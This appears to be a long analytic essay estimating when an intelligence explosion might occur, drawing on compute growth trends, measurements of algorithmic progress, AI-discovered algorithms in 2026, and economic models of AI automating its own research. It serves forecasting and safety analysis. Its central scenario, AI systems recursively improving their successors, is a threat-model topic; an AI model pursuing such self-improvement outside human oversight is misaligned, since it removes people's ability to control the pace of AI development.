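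So far, Cotra's method has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. AI has improved fairly predictably as effective compute has grown, and Alexander sees no change since 2020 big enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. The best candidate is reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024 and do more computing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the best score on its index of AI capabilities rising by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Cotra's trends for training compute do not capture this kind of change.

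Yudkowsky was more accurate about the date. He expected AI well before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed early or because people would find better ones, and most forecasts have since shifted toward earlier dates.

### The latest measurements

The measurements of late 2026 come mainly from Epoch AI, which updated its trends page on 5 November. The growth rates differ greatly from one part of the hardware to another.

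| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Compute of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
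| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Transistor density in IBM's announcements, since 2021 | 1.15× | 5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train AI models grows somewhere between fourfold and sixfold a year. At fivefold a year, it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023, when sales grew sixfold as companies rushed to buy hardware after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may still be slowing, but Epoch AI cautions that the evidence is not statistically significant. Any recent slowdown might also reflect a lull between two generations of chips, because NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chip by July.

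Performance per dollar also moves in jumps. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. A few months of this data can therefore look like either an acceleration or the end of progress, depending on which months are chosen.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers a longer period, from the mid-2000s to 2025. The speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 62% a year. Their release prices doubled every five years, or rose 15% a year. Performance per dollar therefore improved by about 41% a year (1.62 divided by 1.15), not far from Epoch AI's 49%.

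Epoch AI measures stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, according to an Epoch AI count cited by the Longterm Wiki. In January the total was doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.5 million.

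### Better chips, more spending and longer runs

The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Spending per run has grown 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold, so compute should have grown about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), which is close to the measured fivefold.

Spending has grown partly because the runs last longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A longer run costs more even on the same chips, so the value of the chips in use at any one time has grown by 3.5/1.4, or 2.5-fold a year. The full multiplication is:

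1.49 (better chips for the money) × 2.5 (more money for chips) × 1.4 (longer runs) ≈ 5.2

Better chips account for about 24% of the growth in computing power used for AI, more spending on chips for 56%, and longer training runs for 20%. These shares are calculated using logarithms because the three factors multiply together. They are approximate because the measurements cover slightly different years. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs when it counts from 2018.

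Smaller transistors are only part of the 24%. Chip designers have also added circuits made for the arithmetic of neural networks and switched to less precise numbers. Suppose transistor density grows by 15% a year and the whole gain makes computing cheaper, which is generous because newer manufacturing processes also cost more. Density would then explain about 8% of the growth in training compute. Without it, compute would have grown 4.5-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold, and doubled every five and a half months instead of every five.

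Over six years, growth of 15% a year multiplies density by 2.3, while training compute grew by a factor of about 10,000.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about 21% more powerful.

This calculation probably understates the importance of better transistors, because they save energy as well as money, and electricity is becoming scarce. If chips had not improved at all since 2020, companies might have found large data centres too expensive to run and spent less on them.

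### Limits on the build-out

Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue until 2030. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so companies have already planned much of the capacity for 2028. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That is two and a half times the size of Colossus 2, but the recent trend of doubling every seven months, if it continued from November 2026, would give about 6 million by then.

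Longer training runs will probably be the first of the three contributions to stop adding to growth. A run longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to reach this limit in about 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. After that, training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if companies add chips faster than they do now.

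The leading AI companies could keep expanding their compute faster than the world total for a while, because they do not yet use most of the world's AI chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this by taking a larger share of the total, as Epoch AI explains. As their share gets large, there is less left to take, so their growth has to fall towards that of total production, which is now about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute would then double every nine months instead of every five, which is still far faster than Moore's law.

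Money also limits the growth of computing power. If the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2027 and the cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will reach about $43 billion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2033. It would pass Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP, roughly $300 billion for the United States, in 2031 or 2032. Total spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up the build-out further would require dramatic economic changes.

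Power use grows more slowly than compute because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. The figures for the largest data centres imply that efficiency improves by about 43% a year (3.3-fold growth in compute divided by 2.3-fold growth in power). The power capacity of the largest site has still doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The biggest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. If capacity kept doubling at that rate, one site would need about 28 gigawatts by late 2030. In January 2026, all the world's AI data centres together could draw only slightly more than that, about as much as New York State at its peak.

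Memory and packaging, rather than the supply of processors, limited how many AI chips the industry could make in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory right beside the processor, and packaging is the step that joins them. Denser transistors would therefore have done little to increase the number of AI chips that year.

Memory also limits each chip's performance. The memory capacity and bandwidth of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over ten years at these rates, a chip's speed on 16-bit numbers grows about 128-fold, but the rate at which it can fetch data grows only eightfold. Unless software makes better use of each piece of data, the processor spends more of its time waiting for data.

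### What compute growth implies for dates

More compute advances AI by letting companies train larger models, run more experiments to find better methods, and run more copies of a finished model. The capacity to run copies has been growing especially fast. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the 8-bit computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. The rest of the gain came from getting more agent work out of each unit of compute.

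The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If software efficiency had tripled each year since 2020, matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. That is more than ten times Cotra's lifetime anchor, the lowest of her anchors. Grok 4 did not bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so that anchor was too low. Her most heavily weighted anchor, 3 × 10^34 operations, is about 250,000 times larger than the adjusted figure for Grok 4.

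| What continues to improve after mid-2025 | Growth per year | Year in which effective compute reaches 3 × 10^34 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density only | 1.15× | 2114 |
| Chip performance per dollar only | 1.49× | 2056 |
| Training compute, at the pace of chip production | 2.5× | 2039 |
| Training compute, at the pace since 2020 | 5× | 2033 |
| Compute and software together, on Crox's figures | 10.7× | 2030 |

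None of these dates is a forecast, because Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the threshold and no growth rate will stay constant for decades. But the comparison between the rows depends little on the threshold. Growth from transistors alone reaches it in the next century, while growth from all sources reaches it within a few years. A thousandfold error in the threshold would move the first date by nearly fifty years and the second by about three.

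People who expect human-level AI later can point to the limits on money, power and memory. If these limits take hold around 2030 and AI has not yet automated its own research, compute will grow much more slowly afterwards, and each year will bring a smaller chance of success. Shulman's argument therefore implies both that the current boom makes the next few years unusually likely to bring an intelligence explosion and that the wait could be long if they pass without one.

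The growth in AI computing power is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Cotra roughly predicted the rise in spending and the fall in prices while giving transformative AI only an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. Someone who expected transformative AI in the 2050s could therefore have found today's data centre construction unsurprising. Investors would also pay for a great deal of compute if AI were just a very useful product. To use invented figures, if compute was 60% likely to grow this fast with an explosion near and 40% likely without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. That would raise a 10% probability of a near explosion to about 14%, which is still a bigger change than the single-atom transistor or IBM's announcement could justify.

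A slowdown in the late 2020s would be only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the limit on training time makes a slowdown likely with or without one. Fivefold growth that continued well into the 2030s would be much harder to explain without an explosion. Single training runs would cost trillions of dollars, and the most plausible source of so much money and construction would be AI systems already doing a large share of the world's work.

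## How much AI progress comes from software

AI companies are adding compute and also getting more out of each operation. If software efficiency triples each year, as in Crox's comparison, while training compute grows fivefold, software contributes about 40% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Researchers disagree widely about the figure, partly because some software improvements help much more when compute is plentiful.

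### Measuring software progress

Researchers measure software progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute it takes to reach it. Suppose a certain test score took 8.1 × 10^24 operations in 2022 and the requirement falls threefold each year (invented figures). After four threefold reductions, the same score takes 10^23 operations in 2026, which is 1/81 of the original compute.

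A company could instead keep its original compute and train a better model. This model would be as good as one trained with 2022 methods and 81 times the compute only if the new methods save the same proportion of compute in large training runs as in small ones.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted this equation to them:

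L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To represent software progress, the researchers let N and D count for slightly more each year. The equation fitted best when the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still quotes roughly this range.

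If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Compute actually grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more. But Ho and colleagues never observed a 22,000-fold saving in their data, and they warned that recent innovations might bring little benefit to small models.

### Newer estimates

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used newer models and harder tests than earlier researchers, combining 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models within families that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, which showed how much compute alone improves a model. They attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to software. Their estimate depends heavily on which family they use.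 Based on the first two generations of Meta's Llama models, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls four- or fivefold a year, but based on a later generation it falls twentyfold.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They found a 7.5-fold gain from methods shared across the industry between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* more narrowly tracks the model that has reached a given level of capability with the least compute so far. That model may have learned from larger models that reached the same level first.

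Some estimates are lower. The 2024 equation treats all developers as equally good at any given date, although some have better methods than others. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) compared the fitted equation with controlled experiments and concluded that it might overstate the growth rate by a factor of nine. The compute needed would then halve about every six years, a gain of only about 12% a year.

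| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Software's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's correction | 1.12× | 7% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 38% |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 53% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 59% |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | 72% |

The shares assume that training compute grows fivefold a year. The tenfold figure is a guess that Anson Ho, who also worked on the two Ho studies, made in Epoch AI's newsletter. It includes improvements that developers make after the main training run, and its 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold.

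*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies explain part of that fall, leaving about a threefold annual gain from algorithms. This is only a partial check on estimates of software progress, because it measures the efficiency of running models, which can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training them.

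Forecasters often multiply the gains from better algorithms by the growth in hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from better algorithms to get growth of about 11-fold a year. This method is valid only if the algorithms would have improved just as much without the extra hardware.

### Taking the improvements out one at a time

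Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They built a small transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models, with modern components. Then they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

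| Modern component | What it does | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-RMSNorm | Rescales the numbers before each main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Adjusts the model after each batch of text | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model where each word stands | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | Transforms signals inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05× |

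Multiplying the savings measured for four components separately implies that a network with older versions of all four would need 3.55 times as much compute, but when the team tested such a network, it needed only 1.33 times as much. The researchers compare swapping in an older component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run even worse than a Model T because its other parts do not fit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

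They also found that, at this small scale, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. Other studies suggest a further twofold saving from "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word, threefold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces. These four savings multiply to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

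### Gains that grow with compute

To look for the missing gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. For each design, they fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the loss that no model can get rid of, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α shows how quickly extra compute helps. It was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. An LSTM that has to match a transformer therefore needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so it rises about 2.4-fold whenever its compute rises tenfold. At the compute levels of 2017, the saving was already about 77-fold.

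A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so most of the later improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale.

The other innovation whose value grew with scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that both should grow about equally, which in this case means roughly tenfold each. This change, known as Chinchilla scaling, makes little difference in small training runs.

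Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. They attribute a 352-fold gain in efficiency to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold to Chinchilla scaling and 2.6-fold to everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 operations, algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would provide in ten years.

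The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, so the extrapolation spans a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with curves that still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. The main conclusion is more certain, because the two innovations account for most of the progress across this whole range.

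When an algorithmic improvement yields larger gains at larger scales, it can also be mistaken for new progress after developers have adopted it. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, their algorithms would still seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM. In one such comparison, Gundlach and colleagues found apparent progress of 63% a year against LSTMs but none against an ordinary transformer.

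### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested them by trying different combinations of public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give.

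These gains may shrink in larger models. A small model has limited capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, whereas a large model can learn from both good and poor text. The runs were also too small to capture the gains from methods that help at large scale. Patel and Han argue that research on model design mattered mainly because it made more compute usable, for example by keeping long training runs stable.

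Some of the best data comes from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute. But developers had to train BERT first. Estimates that count only the small model's compute therefore attribute some of the larger training run's contribution to software, which probably helps explain MIRI's very high figure.

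OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of tests and costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this saving into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the program more closely to the chips, and eightfold from better data. On that guess, hardware provided 28% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

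### Why hardware and algorithms are partly one input

If an algorithm's value depends on compute, progress can't be divided neatly into a software share and a compute share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence, in which capability equals training compute (T) times algorithm quality (A), up to a maximum of T × T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases.

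The history of the largest models is consistent with compute driving most progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to their training compute. Software mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers. The 80–90% figure is probably somewhat too high for the industry as a whole. In their data, the compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, partly because they started from Meta's Llama 2, which used far less compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.

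Compute also helps researchers find algorithms, as Shulman argued. An improvement that saves little in a small experiment is easy to miss. Conversely, many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that plentiful compute makes the best ideas hard to overlook. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

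Researchers are still finding some improvements that save a fixed proportion of compute and others whose savings grow with scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which Muon, a newer way of adjusting a model during training, matched AdamW with 52% of the compute. If that saving is the same at every scale, it is equivalent to slightly less than one doubling of hardware. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changes to model design, such as enlarging the model during training, whose savings increase with scale. The savings from mixture of experts may also increase with scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant twofold, but Forethought points to later studies that found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute.

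Scale cannot explain all of the progress. Epoch AI notes that AI kept improving over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Even where past progress did depend on scale, it is uncertain what would happen if compute stopped growing. Algorithms might improve more slowly, as they would have if compute had stopped growing in the past. But today's compute may also have made possible improvements that earlier researchers could not have found, and automated researchers could work through them quickly. The role of scale matters a great deal for a software-only intelligence explosion, because estimates of the returns to research effort usually attribute all the measured progress to research.

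### The transformer and the chips it needed

The transformer's history shows why AI needed both better chips and better algorithms. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word, so it cannot start on word 500 until it has finished word 499. A graphics chip can perform thousands of calculations at once, but most of an LSTM's calculations have to wait for earlier ones. Processing many texts at once uses more of the chip, but the LSTM still has to read each text in order.

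Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It relates the words of a passage to each other directly, and in training it can do this for all of them at once, which suits graphics chips. The 77-fold saving in 2017 counts only arithmetic operations, so it leaves out the transformer's further advantage of keeping more of the chip busy. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated the saving at only 7.2-fold, but said this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

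In 1998, AI programs had about 500 MIPS available, according to Moravec, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations over a year. If someone had invented the transformer then, they could have trained a model with a few million parameters, like the small models in the 2025 experiments. It would have beaten an LSTM, but nobody would have seen it as a step towards human-level AI.

If hardware had improved as it did but nobody had discovered the transformer or Chinchilla scaling, developers would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute, or 1.7 × 10^25 operations, to match a model that took 1.3 × 10^22 operations in 2023. With compute growing fivefold a year, they would have been delayed by more than four years, or longer if LSTMs could not make good use of so many chips at once. The gap would also have widened as models grew.

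### Looking for an acceleration

Software has been improving quickly since at least 2012, long before AI systems could do much of the research. Continued progress at the same rate is therefore only weak evidence that an intelligence explosion is near. A clear acceleration would be stronger evidence.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues tested how soon their scale of capability would reveal an acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, they could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration. Even if it detected every real doubling, an alarm would be at most 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with an acceleration as without one. An alarm would therefore raise a 10% probability of an acceleration to at most about 23%.

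When applied to real models, the method showed a 1.95-fold acceleration in progress around April 2024, just short of the doubling it was meant to detect. The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models later that year. People developed those models, so an acceleration in AI progress does not by itself show that AI systems are doing the work of improving AI.

### Algorithms that AI found in 2026

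In October and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI produced new algorithms for two of the most common calculations in computing. Andreas Maier describes one of them in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, takes up most of a transformer's time. The method taught in schools needs about n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. OpenAI's models found a method that needs about n^2.25 for very large tables, and proved that no method can have a lower exponent. The best previous exponent was about 2.37.

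An exponent describes only how the work grows as the tables get larger. With n at 10,000, n³ is 10^12 and n^2.25 is 10^9, a thousand times smaller, but the new method's full count is n^2.25 times a constant that can be huge. If the constant were a million (an invented figure), the new method would save work only when n passed 100 million. A single table of that size, with 16-bit numbers, would fill the memory of about 70,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips. The tables in AI models usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

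Earlier records had the same problem. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen replaced eight smaller multiplications with seven, which lowers the exponent to 2.81 and is sometimes useful. The methods that later brought it down to 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them. AI chips also contain circuits for the ordinary method, and a method with fewer operations can lose its advantage by moving more data or adding rounding errors. The new exponent is therefore a major advance in theory, but it gives no reason to expect cheaper AI training.

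The other calculation is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual fast method takes about n log n steps. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an algorithm in October that needs very slightly fewer. According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026), OpenAI's models cut the count to about n times the square root of log n the following month and proved that this is the minimum in the standard model of computation. For a million data points, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5. If both methods had the same constant factor, the new one would therefore take about 4.5 times fewer steps, and a modestly larger constant would cancel that saving. Language models also make little use of Fourier transforms.

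These results are evidence about an intelligence explosion mainly because AI found them, and less because of what they save. Finding better algorithms is part of the work of improving AI, and people had looked for these for decades. To use invented figures, if AI was 40% likely to achieve this by now with an explosion near and 20% likely without one, the likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise a 10% probability of a near explosion to about 18%. The ratio is only 2 because a computer can check a proof quickly and cheaply, whereas testing whether a training method works at scale may require a very large and expensive training run.

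## Could software alone produce an explosion?

The AI systems that found new algorithms in 2026 ran on existing chips. If such systems could take over all of AI research and keep building better successors, an intelligence explosion would not require any hardware milestone. A software-only intelligence explosion is one that happens with a fixed stock of hardware. In practice, companies would keep adding chips, so requiring fixed hardware is a demanding test.

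Much recent work starts from a model that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published in March 2025 with Forethought, a research organisation. They asked whether progress would keep speeding up once AI could do every task in AI research.

### More researchers against harder problems

Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy model in which equally good AI researchers each write one paper a month, and the papers make AI run more efficiently. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The model starts with one researcher, and the first doubling takes two papers, or two months.

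Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers then take three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers take 4.5 months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and the doubling after that takes about five weeks. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so in the model infinitely many would fit into eight months.

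Discoveries get harder in both versions. An explosion only requires the difficulty to grow more slowly than the workforce. The threshold is the point where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the previous one.

The returns to research effort, written r, measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If cumulative input must triple for each doubling of efficiency, r is about 0.63 (log 2 divided by log 3). If it must grow by a factor of 1.5, r is about 1.7. The dividing line for an explosion is r = 1. Software improvements also make AI more capable, and Eth and Davidson count such an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much useful research as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

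### The condition for an explosion

Chan and colleagues make the condition precise with an equation that economists use for innovation. In suitable units, it is

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software and E is the amount of research effort. λ measures the returns to parallel effort: if it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work, it is lower. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. The condition follows in four steps:

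1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, E^λ × A^(−β). More effort raises it and harder ideas lower it.
2. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Each doubling of effort then brings λ/β doublings of software, so r = λ/β.
3. When AI does all the research and compute is not a limit, better software means proportionally more research effort. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β).
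4. Since β = λ/r, the growth rate varies as A^(λ(1 − 1/r)).

The exponent is positive when r is above 1 and negative when r is below 1. With λ at 1 and r at 1.5, it is one third, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). With r at 0.8 it is minus one quarter, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 16%. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next few go as follows:

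| r (with λ = 1) | Change in growth rate per doubling | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −26% | 100 days |
| 0.8 | −16% | 61 days |
| 1 | none | 30 days |
| 1.5 | +26% | 12 days |
| 3 | +59% | 5 days |

Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the recent yearly improvement of the best AI systems, which also includes gains from more and better hardware.

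Full automation would also cause a jump in research effort, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. If AI matched experts without needing more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading companies employ thousands.

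The jump could be much smaller at first. Eth and Davidson point out that the earliest systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast research effort has grown with how fast software has improved. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimization), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, they guessed that r for AI software was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers would no longer get more computing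 power for experiments each year.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates for three fields of AI in 2025, and Chan and colleagues rely on these estimates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates returns separately and lists Ho and Whitfill's figures for language models and computer vision only for comparison.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
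|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The data are also thin. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort using scientific publications in each field, which misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models connect their layers using a method from image recognition research. Ho and Whitfill also used a single average rate of software progress for each field, which assumes that progress was steady.

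Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. With a weight of two thirds on compute, r is about 0.96. Switching from publications to one company's records therefore moves r for language models from well above the dividing line to just below it.

Chan and colleagues used the publication-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months.

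That result depends on a λ of 1.40, which is implausible. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but people who work in parallel usually get in each other's way. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in effort at full automation. Including that jump would shorten both estimates.

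In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden started from the image-recognition figure and adjusted it step by step for AI that automates research around 2030.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
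| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| People have already made the easier discoveries by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. Only the starting value was measured directly, and each adjustment to it is larger than the gap between the estimate of 1.2 and the explosion threshold of 1. For example, if the capability gains from more efficient training added nothing to r, the same steps would give about 0.6.

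### Can researchers replace experiments?

The condition r > 1 assumes that compute is not a limit. But AI researchers test ideas by training models, and millions of automated researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips to do so. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experimental compute.

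Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A high value means that companies can easily replace one with the other. To see why it matters, suppose that researchers and compute start out equally important and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed:

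| σ | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |

At 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could not do more than double the output.

Whitfill and Wu derived the condition for a software-only explosion in each case. In terms of r, their results are:

- **If σ is above 1**, the condition is still r > 1, because researchers can always find ways round the shortage of compute.
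- **If σ is exactly 1**, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour, so r would have to exceed 3. All of their central estimates fall short of that.
- **If σ is below 1**, compute puts a ceiling on research effort. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

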